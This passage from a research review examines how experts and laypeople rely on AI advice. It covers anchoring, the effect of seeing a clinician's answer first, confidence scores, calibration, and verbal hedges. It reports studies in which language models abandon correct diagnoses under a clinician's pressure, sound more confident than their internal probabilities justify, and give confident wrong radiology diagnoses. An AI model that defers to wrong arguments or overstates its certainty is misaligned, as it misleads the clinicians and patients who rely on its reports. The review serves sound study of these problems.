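A colleague's opinion can also be an anchor. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares an AI with a radiologist as the first of two readers of mammograms from 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers and could accept, dismiss or add to the first reader's marks. The odds that they would overturn a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a radiologist. An AI's answer is therefore not always a stronger anchor than a person's, although this AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, probably because it raised more false alarms than the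 radiologists.

Human-first workflows could also take longer, but the evidence is weak. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies of AI that detects small growths on lung scans. On average, reading took 78 seconds longer with the AI as a "second reader" (radiology's term for human-first) and 11 seconds less with the AI as a "concurrent reader" (which marks the scan from the start). Neither change was statistically significant, and the review did not compare the two workflows directly.

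### Where AI summaries appear on a page

AI-generated summaries often appear above the material they summarize, where they can anchor readers' judgement. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this placement on 278 laypeople choosing products for a friend. Participants rated four products after reading a description, and again after reading an AI summary and a set of customer reviews, in either order. The researchers varied whether each source was positive or negative.

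On a five-point scale, an AI summary moved participants' attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points when they read it before the reviews, but by only 0.4 when they read it after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, which suggests that the summary's smaller effect wasn't just due to readers already knowing more by the time they saw it.

Many participants underestimated how much the summaries affected them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it influenced them more than the reviews did in 27–28%. Experts may respond differently when they can check a summary against a patient's records and the decision has more serious consequences than what a friend buys.

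### When the AI sees the expert's answer first

Another problem with human-first workflows is that the expert's answer may influence a language model. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's views, then compared 58 sets of AI output with the clinicians' initial answers. The AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of human-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases, where the AI had not seen them. It included all of the clinician's suggested next steps in 52% of human-first cases and 24% of AI-first cases.

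This drift can make agreement look like independent confirmation. Suppose a doctor is 60% sure of a diagnosis, and an independent AI would suggest that diagnosis 80% of the time if it is correct and 20% of the time if it is wrong. The AI's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and should raise the doctor's confidence to 86%. If the AI sees the doctor's answer first, and this raises those figures to 95% and 80%, the ratio falls to about 1.2 and agreement should raise the doctor's confidence only to 64%. A doctor who does not know about the drift will become too confident.

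The 58 outputs covered only two of the trial's six cases, but a larger follow-up found the same pattern. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each model analysed a case alone, then again after seeing a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps.

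Expert input raised the models' chance of including the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Part of this gain probably came from copying, because the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis. When the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models' chance of including it fell by an average of 5.4 points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while two versions of Gemini 3 Pro were almost unaffected.

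Models that resist bad arguments may also resist good ones. When a simulated clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer 97% of the time. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned at greater length did so only 6–7% of the time. But when they were wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, they accepted it in 26–28% of cases. This trade-off may differ in newer models.

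For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's analysis before entering the clinician's. The clinician doesn't have to see that analysis first. Software could keep the clinician's and the AI's answers hidden from each other until both are complete, which would keep the two judgements independent. In Everett and colleagues' human-first workflow, clinicians pasted the case and their own answers into the system together, so the AI had their answers when it analysed the case.

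Lopez and colleagues also tried telling the models that the clinician was not confident. In the three models they tested, this recovered most or all of the diagnostic accuracy lost to misleading input, and the models still benefited from expert input. It also made them less likely to repeat most of the clinician's harmful suggestions, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous ones.

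## Does a numerical confidence score lead experts to rely on AI when they should?

A confidence score, such as "80% confident", gives the probability that a piece of AI advice is right. People usually follow advice less when its score is low, and scores also made laypeople's decisions more accurate in several experiments. There is much less evidence from experts. Experts respond to scores, but no experiment has clearly shown that scores help them catch the AI's mistakes.

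### Calibration in ten cases

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, define this for an AI that estimates the probability of an outcome, such as a disease. The AI is perfectly calibrated if, for every score *b*:

P(outcome occurs | score = *b*) = *b*

If an AI's confidence scores are calibrated, then, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of disease have the disease. Likewise, the diagnoses it gives with 30% confidence are right 30% of the time.

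Suppose an AI makes ten diagnoses, choosing each time from several possible diseases. It is right in four of the first five cases and two of the last five. The table shows three ways of scoring the same diagnoses.

| | Cases 1–5 | Cases 6–10 | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that are right | 80% | 40% | – |
| Varying scores | 80% | 40% | Yes |
| Constant scores | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| Inflated scores | 99% | 80% | No |

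Ten cases are too few to test a real system's calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated AI that gave ten diagnoses a score of 80% would get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time. In larger tests, many systems are poorly calibrated. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues note in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) that neural networks' scores are often miscalibrated, and that large language models in particular tend to be overconfident.

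### When a score can improve decisions

Suppose an expert working alone gets 60% of cases right in both halves of the table. Always following the AI gives six correct diagnoses, and so, on average, does always ignoring it. With the varying scores, the expert can follow the AI in the first five cases and use their own judgement in the other five, which gives an average of 4 + 3 = 7 correct diagnoses. The constant scores are just as well calibrated, but the expert can't use them to decide when to follow the AI. A score is useful only if it separates right advice from wrong advice and the expert acts on the difference.

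The inflated scores do separate the two. An expert who believed them would follow the AI every time and get six right, while one who had learned from experience that "80%" meant 40% could get seven.

For the score to improve decisions, the expert must also be better than the AI on the cases where the score is low. If the expert would get only 40% of the last five cases right, the best possible result is six, whatever the score. This problem arose in an early experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020). Participants trusted the AI more when its confidence score was higher, but their decisions did not improve significantly. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), this was because people also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence.

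### Uncertainty in the case and in the model

An AI can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the available information about a case does not settle the answer, as when two diseases look identical on an X-ray. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A model trained on X-rays of adults may give its diagnosis of a child a low confidence score, even if a children's radiologist would find the answer obvious. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) explains that more training examples can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Reducing aleatoric uncertainty requires a new kind of information about the case, such as a blood test.

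A score of 60% doesn't show which of these two situations applies, but they call for different responses. If the X-ray is ambiguous, the expert will probably struggle with it too, and should order another test or consider which mistake would be worse. If the model was trained on too few similar patients, the expert may have relevant knowledge that the model lacks, and should rely more on their own judgement.

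LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs what they would want to see if an autonomous prescribing system referred an uncertain case to them. When the evidence supported several treatments, they preferred a summary of the competing options. When the system had data on too few similar patients, they were more likely to want no recommendation. These answers show that clinicians see why the two kinds of uncertainty should be distinguished, but the survey did not test whether they would act on the difference.

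Holstein and colleagues did test behaviour, but with laypeople rather than experts. In their first experiment, 80 online participants estimated the prices of 12 US houses, saw an AI's price range for each, and could then revise their estimates. A tutorial attributed the AI's uncertainty either to natural variation in house prices or to gaps in the AI's knowledge, and participants had to pass a test on the tutorial.

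Participants gave the advice less weight when its range was wider. If their first estimate fell outside the range, each 10-point increase in the AI's stated uncertainty lowered the weight of advice by about 0.03 when they had read about natural variation and 0.05 when they had read about gaps in knowledge. The difference between these two figures could be due to chance. Participants whose first estimate fell inside the range moved much less towards its middle, and the width of the range had little effect on how far they moved.

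In the second experiment, with 80 other people, some participants saw only the range, while others also saw each kind of uncertainty rated from very low to very high. The average weight of advice was similar in the two groups (0.48 and 0.45). Among those who saw the ratings, the average weight fell from 0.88 when both uncertainties were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. The median with both very high was zero, so at least half of those responses ignored or nearly ignored the advice. The two kinds of uncertainty reduced reliance by similar amounts.

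In *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), 240 participants predicted health insurance costs. Both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty reduced trust, but aleatoric uncertainty reduced it more.

Treating the two kinds alike may have been sensible in the house-price experiments. In the first experiment, participants saw only four facts about each house, such as its living space and the average income in the area, so they had little knowledge to fill the AI's gaps. An estate agent who knew the neighbourhood would have had more reason to treat the two kinds differently. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether experts would do so.

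### How a calibrated score can mislead a rational user

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that calibrated confidence scores do not always let a rational user make the best decisions. They assume that such a user never trusts a prediction less because its confidence is higher. For example, a doctor who would treat a patient when both the doctor and the AI put the chance of benefit at 70% would also treat the patient if both put it at 80%. In some situations, no decision rule that meets this assumption leads to the best decisions, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's own confidence rises with the true probability.

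The next example adds numbers to a case from their proof. It divides 600 patients into six equal groups by how strongly the doctor suspects a disease and by the AI's estimate. The table shows the share of each group that has the disease.

| Doctor's suspicion | AI says 40% | AI says 50% | AI says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | no patients |
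| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is calibrated. Of the 300 patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of disease, 20 + 20 + 80 = 120 have it. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, since 20%, 50% and 60% of patients at its three levels have the disease.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the doctor should treat the three groups in which 80% have the disease, which is the right decision for 480 patients, or 80%. But among patients the AI scores at 50%, this means treating those who look moderately suspicious and sending home those who look very suspicious. A doctor who treats both of these groups instead will be right for 420 patients, or 70%, the best possible result for anyone who counts higher suspicion and higher scores as reasons to treat.

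The AI is calibrated across all patients but not among those whose cases the doctor finds most suspicious. This could happen if, for example, a harmless scar both alarmed the doctor and raised the AI's score.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score human-aligned if the true probability never falls when the AI's score or the user's own confidence rises. One way to achieve this is multicalibration, which means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the AI would then show either 20% or 80% for every patient, and the doctor could simply follow it. The software would need the doctor's estimate to calculate the score, so this requires a human-first workflow.

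To see whether alignment matters in practice, they analysed the answers of 471 laypeople on four tasks: dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, recognizing cities and guessing incomes. The AI's confidence scores were best aligned in the city task, the only one where people using the AI outperformed the AI alone. This fits the theory, but the four tasks differed in many other ways.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran an experiment with 703 participants. In each round of a card game, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw the AI's probability that the drawn card was red, and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three groups, but the researchers skewed the visible cards in two of them to change how well its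 scores aligned with participants' confidence. When participants started with the worse guess, they switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the least aligned group.

The three groups saw different selections of cards, which may account for some of this gap. A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because its cards were skewed in the same way as those of the least aligned group, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's scores to improve alignment. The adjustment increased the share of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points. Misalignment is a problem in theory, but there is no evidence yet that correcting it would help experts much.

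### Do scores make laypeople more accurate?

In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023), 201 online participants tried to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs. They chose from six labels, first without AI advice and then with the labels ranked by the AI. About half also saw the AI's probability for each label, with a coloured bar.

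| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | 36% |
| With the AI's ranking | 52% |
| With the ranking and probabilities | 57% |
| Always choosing the AI's first label | 59% |

The probabilities raised accuracy, but participants still did slightly worse than if they had always chosen the AI's first label. The probabilities may have helped mainly by leading participants to follow an AI that was much better at the task than they were.

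Among participants who saw no probabilities, those who said they knew more about animals were more confident in their answers. Among those who saw probabilities, confidence was about the same at every level of knowledge, because people who knew little were more confident than their counterparts in the first group and people who knew a lot were less confident. Subramanian and colleagues see this as a sign that scores can reduce overconfidence. But participants rated their own knowledge, few if any were experts, and nobody who saw the probabilities claimed to know a lot about plants.

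Other results are mixed. Marusich and colleagues, cited by Holstein and colleagues, found that information about uncertainty improved performance in three experiments. The format may also matter. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* describes a study by Cao and colleagues that tested different ways of presenting an AI's uncertainty in a skin cancer screening task. When the uncertainty appeared as a frequency, such as "7 out of 10", participants adjusted their reliance more appropriately and were less inclined to favour advice that confirmed their first answer. The quality of their decisions also depended on their age and familiarity with statistics, so a format that works for the public may not have the same effect on doctors.

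### Miscalibrated scores

Bad calibration can make a score less useful. In a study of 184 people solving logic puzzles, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues compared well-calibrated and miscalibrated scores and found that the well-calibrated ones improved accuracy by 20%.

Yet Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez cite research by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people sometimes made better decisions with uncalibrated scores. One possible reason is that an exaggerated score can compensate for people giving the AI too little weight, as the radiologists did in Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. According to a model fitted to their answers, the exaggeration would have to be large. Suppose a radiologist starts at a probability of 50%, and independent evidence from the AI should raise it to 82%. To get the average radiologist to 82%, the AI would have to present its evidence as strong enough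 to justify 99.7%. A colleague who took the 99.7% at face value would see almost no reason to check the scan.

A score that is too cautious may be useful in training. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They were right about 70% of the time, but almost half of their estimates were either at most 10% or at least 90%. They then practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate AI. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were usually much closer to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the AI's answers.

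When participants later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious scores were better calibrated. Their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where 0 is perfect. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points in all three groups. The test measured what people had learned from the AI, so it is not evidence for showing cautious scores to experts who are deciding real cases.

In an experiment by Li and colleagues, working with an AI shifted people's confidence in themselves towards the AI's average confidence, and the change persisted. Most participants were already overconfident, and their calibration got worse. An expert who regularly sees scores of 95% might likewise become too sure of their own diagnoses.

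### Evidence from experts

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with an AI's classification and a score for its uncertainty. Three classifications were right with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts agreed with the wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses (40%). Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent over-reliance.

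This result is weaker evidence against confidence scores than it seems. In half of the 30 responses, the score indicated that the wrong classification was reliable. If all 12 agreements with the AI came from those responses, the experts rejected every error that the score marked as unreliable. The experiment also had no group working without scores, so the experts might have accepted even more errors without them.

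A confidence score does not draw attention to errors made with high confidence, which even a perfectly calibrated AI makes. Suppose such an AI gives 900 diagnoses a score of 95% and 100 diagnoses a score of 60%. It will make about 45 mistakes in the first group and 40 in the second. An expert who checks only the low-scoring diagnoses will miss more than half of the errors.

The five experts then saw which features of each image had caused the AI's uncertainty. This generally made them more confident in the right classifications and less confident in the wrong ones with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong classifications with low uncertainty. In four responses, experts became more confident in these wrong answers, each time giving the reason that the AI's uncertainty matched their own.

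The method can also suggest what to find out next. In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, and about half of its uncertainty came from the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist said that doctors would need to know how much he smoked.

In the nurse-scheduling study, nurses and shift planners used forecasts of patients' care needs and staff absences. Each forecast came with a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The nurses and planners often misinterpreted the ranges, and the ranges also made them less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence is appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but only if planners understand what the range means.

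Two experiments described earlier also suggest that experts use scores imperfectly. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment received all the AI's advice as probabilities, and uncertain predictions made them less accurate. The veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's output first seem to have responded more to its flags than to the underlying scores.

### Do the findings from laypeople apply to experts?

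Experts probably also rely less on advice with a low confidence score, since people do so in several tasks and it is a sensible response. But experts are unlikely to benefit as much as the participants in the experiment with plants and animals. The AI in that experiment was much more accurate than the participants, so they could gain just by agreeing with it more often, whereas a radiologist who is as accurate as the AI could not.

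Experts could gain more than laypeople from a confidence score when the AI's uncertainty comes from gaps in its knowledge, because they may be able to fill them. They could gain less when a scan is ambiguous, or when they already discount good advice and treat a modest score as another reason to ignore it. The mathematical limits of calibration apply to everyone, but they may matter more to experts who study the same image as the AI and are misled by the same signs.

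An experiment could settle much of this by showing radiologists the same correct and incorrect AI diagnoses with and without calibrated confidence scores, and counting the errors they catch at each level of confidence. If radiologists with scores caught more of the AI's low-confidence errors but fewer of its high-confidence ones, the value of the scores would depend on how many errors of each kind the AI makes.

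## How do people read a language model's expressions of doubt?

People trust a language model's answer less when it starts with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". But readers differ widely in the probabilities they attach to such phrases, and models often write confidently even when their internal calculations indicate uncertainty. Almost all the evidence on how people read a model's expressions of doubt comes from laypeople. The evidence on experts mostly concerns how they interpret each other's words.

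### What experts mean by "likely"

A verbal probability is a word or phrase, such as "likely" or "possible", that expresses how probable something is. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) asked 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets to put percentages on eight such phrases, each describing how likely a person was to belong to an insurgent group. On average, the highest estimate for a phrase was 64 percentage points above the lowest. The table compares the median answer for some of the phrases with the midpoint of the range that British intelligence guidelines assign to each.

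| Phrase | Median answer | British guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 30% | 2.5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% | 15% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 45% |
| Likely | 70% | 65% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 97.5% |

Participants' estimates of the probability meant by "remote chance" ranged from 5% to 65%. They were not native English speakers, which may explain some of the spread. But when a phrase appeared twice, they gave the same number 84% of the time, so the spread came mostly from differences between people.

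How people interpret a probability word also depends on the event it describes. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean a probability of 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. The researchers suggest that even 10% may seem high for an avalanche.

In medicine, averages can hide differences in how individuals interpret expressions of doubt. *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (1986) found that physicians, medical students and other professionals gave almost identical median percentages for 12 expressions. *Communication in radiology* found that radiologists and the doctors who read their reports ranked terms such as "suggestive of" similarly on average, but that individuals varied widely. Similar averages therefore do little to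 ensure that a doctor reads a particular colleague's report as intended. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) compared phrases in X-ray reports with CT scans of the same patients, and found that how well they matched depended on the radiologist and the disease.

Imprecise wording can also make a finding seem more doubtful than it is. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, researchers reassessed the wording of scan reports against fixed levels of certainty, without looking at the scans again. The share of reports that left the diagnosis open fell from 15.5% to 12.0%.

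### Adding numbers to the words

Readers understand expressions of doubt more accurately when the text also gives numbers. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 members of the public statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. With words alone, readers' ranges overlapped with the official range for each phrase by 32% on average. When the official range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", the overlap was 66%. A link to a table of definitions or a box that appeared under the cursor helped much less, probably because many readers did not use them.

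Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, found that 41 intelligence analysts were about equally split between preferring words and preferring numbers for communicating uncertainty, although most considered numbers more informative. About a quarter gave a best estimate for "likely" or "unlikely" that was inconsistent with the upper and lower limits they gave at another point.

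The analysts also confused probability with confidence, which intelligence reports state separately. "Likely, with low confidence" means that the event is probable but the evidence for that estimate is weak. Lower confidence should therefore widen the range around the estimate, but the analysts and laypeople mainly changed the estimate itself. Readers may make the same mistake when a language model writes "this is probably pneumonia, but I'm not very confident."

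### From the model's probabilities to the reader's judgement

A language model's text may not express the doubt that its internal probabilities indicate. Readers may also misjudge the doubt that the text does express.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the combined effect of these two gaps with 301 online participants. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the researchers used these probabilities as a measure of the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "true".

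Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Their estimates were generally too high. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time. People may overestimate a model less on questions it usually gets right.

Participants also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

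| Source of the confidence rating | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's internal probability | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| People reading its explanation | 59% | 60% | 59% |

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write several versions of each explanation, beginning with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence rose with each step. This suggests that much of the problem was that the models' usual text contained few signs of doubt.

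Readers were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, even though the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They were least confident when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". A persuasive rationale can have the same effect on radiologists as the long explanations had here, but in this case length alone seems to have raised readers' confidence.

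To estimate the benefit of more honest wording, the researchers kept only the ratings from cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In those cases, participants' confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing answers, so no participant used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

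The matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They could recognize a doubtful answer but did not know enough to find a better one. Experts might know enough, so the matched wording could help them more than it helped these participants.

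Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why models sound surer than they are. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer long, detailed ones, which may teach models to write too convincingly. A model also writes its explanation after choosing an answer, and may then produce whatever text best fits that choice.

### How strong a phrase has to be

Verbalised uncertainty is doubt that a model states in its text, as a phrase or a number. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on trivia answers that began with different phrases.

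| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People almost never relied on an answer that began with "I'm not sure, maybe". Among the more confident phrases, even small changes in wording made a large difference. Reliance differed by 32 percentage points between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", which mean much the same. The phrases came from a simulated task, not from real model answers, so the results measure how strongly people react to each phrase but not whether those reactions were justified.

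### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether first-person and impersonal expressions of doubt affect people differently. They asked 404 online workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). Participants could follow links or search the internet. Asterisks mark significant differences from the group that saw answers without hedges.

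| | No AI | AI, no hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4%* | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2%* | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 |

First-person hedges reduced participants' agreement with the model and raised their accuracy. Further analysis suggested that participants were accepting fewer of the model's wrong answers. The group shown these hedges also searched the internet more often when an answer was hedged (34.1%) than when it was not (23.0%).

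Whether first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones is less certain. When Kim and colleagues compared the group shown first-person hedges with the group shown impersonal ones, only willingness to use the AI differed significantly. The effect on agreement was clearer in the impersonal group, where agreement fell from 84.7% for unhedged answers to 70.9% for hedged ones. In the first-person group, it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which could be due to chance.

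"I'm not sure" suggests that the system lacks information someone else might have, which is a reason to look further, while "It's not clear" can suggest that nobody knows. A reader who responds differently to the two phrases may therefore be making a sensible inference.

The gain in accuracy depended on how inaccurate the AI was. Kim and colleagues added hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The AI was right only half of the time, while people without it, almost all of whom searched the internet, were right 74.2% of the time. Random hedges were therefore likely to improve people's accuracy with this AI, but could reduce it with a more accurate one.

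### Marking the whole answer or its parts

A language model can be sure of one claim and unsure of the next. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, studied whether it helps to show where the doubt lies. They gave 192 online participants eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. The text of each answer was the same for everyone, but the display of uncertainty differed:

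- **Whole answer:** a bar showing one uncertainty score
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score
- **Words:** red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

A fourth group saw no uncertainty information. Asterisks again mark significant differences from that group.

| | None | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
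|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

None of the displays made participants more accurate. Shading individual words increased agreement with the AI, perhaps because an answer with only a few red words looks mostly reliable. The probability of a word is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model may assign similar probabilities to "often" and "usually" even when it has no uncertainty about the medical facts.

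The diagram of reasoning steps made participants less sure of themselves but also less likely to check. They clicked on a source for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group given no uncertainty information, and they searched the internet less. Some may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. That is risky because the scores came from the model, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

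Villavicencio and colleagues compared three realistic displays, but they calculated the uncertainty differently for each one and also changed its visual form. The results therefore do not isolate the effect of finer detail.

### Experts as readers

None of these experiments on AI wording tested participants as experts in the task. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most laypeople could not answer, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded people with medical jobs. Little is known about how a radiologist or an intelligence analyst responds to a model's "I'm not sure".

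Experts have more knowledge to fall back on, but they also read expressions of doubt according to the habits of their profession. A radiologist who uses "suggestive of" for a strong suspicion may read the phrase the same way in a model's text, although the model may use it much more loosely.

### How well models state their own confidence

Paying careful attention to a model's expressions of doubt helps only if its stated confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. In radiology, the best models are now almost as accurate as experts on one difficult test, but their confidence is a less reliable guide to whether they are right. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test to compare leading models with radiologists. On the first version, radiologists were right 83% of the time and the best model about 30%, according to The Decoder's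 *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

The second version, from August 2026, also tests confidence. Sixteen models diagnosed 200 cases, rated their confidence from 0 to 4, and could answer "I don't know". A confident correct diagnosis earned full points, a confident wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, nearly matching the radiologists, but scored lower than Claude Fable 5.

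An invented example shows how this can happen. The maximum score of 2,000 points is 10 per case. A model that answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right and 80 wrong scores (120 − 80) × 10 = 400. If it said "I don't know" in 50 of the cases it got wrong, it would score (120 − 30) × 10 = 900 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

The Decoder reports that several leading models made many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Models with downloadable weights and models built for medicine did worse. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong. The results do not cover models released after August. They concern ratings on a fixed scale, so they do not show whether the phrases in a model's ordinary reports are any more reliable.

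Training can improve a model's stated confidence. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes a method that helped medical image models make fewer wrong recommendations by letting them withhold advice when their confidence was low. Models without it made recommendations however hard the questions were. The test used multiple-choice questions, which are simpler than writing a radiology report.

### Doubts that do not fit a percentage

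Better-calibrated numbers may not be enough for some professional decisions. Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Quantification* that some kinds of doubt should not be expressed as a probability. They accept that a physician can use a figure such as a 70% chance of bacterial infection, but contrast this with the case of a patient who visits often with vague, changing complaints that might point to domestic abuse. The physician has to decide how to interpret the symptoms, whether to ask directly, and what to write in the record, since the record could affect the patient's safety.

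More data would not fully settle these questions, because reasonable professionals can interpret the same situation differently and values are at stake. Delacroix and colleagues call this hermeneutic uncertainty and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. They worry that a system that reports only percentages will distract physicians from such questions, and that they will gradually lose the skill of noticing them. They suggest that the AI could instead report that the pattern of visits "warrants attention to family dynamics" and recommend giving the patient more time to talk. Physicians, ethicists and patient advocates would work out the wording together.

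The main objection is that people misread vague words. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that research consistently criticizes the use of verbal probabilities alone. In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies of laypeople, the average probability that participants assigned to "common" ranged from 34% to 71% across studies. "Warrants attention" could be just as unclear, since one physician might take it as a routine reminder and another as a strong suspicion of abuse. Dhami and colleagues add that verbal probabilities can seem to recommend an action even when the writer doesn't intend one.

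Numbers avoid this ambiguity but can still be wrong. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that people's numerical estimates are often overconfident, and the radiology results show the same problem in language models. A figure of 70% for suspected abuse would look precise even if the model had no sound basis for it.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Whether a patient is being abused is a matter of fact, so a system could give a calibrated probability if there is enough evidence to estimate one. The decision to record the suspicion also depends on the patient's wishes and on the harm that either choice could cause, so the system could raise that question in words without implying an answer. Delacroix and colleagues did not test how physicians would respond to such messages.

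## Is a list of possible answers, or no answer, better than a single answer?

The best evidence that lists help experts is one experiment with a simulated AI, in which cardiologists read heart traces more accurately with a list of possible diagnoses than with a single diagnosis. Among laypeople, lists helped most when they were short or when the AI's first answer was usually wrong. Withholding doubtful answers protects experts from some of the AI's errors. However, clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld an answer missed more needed treatments than they did without AI.

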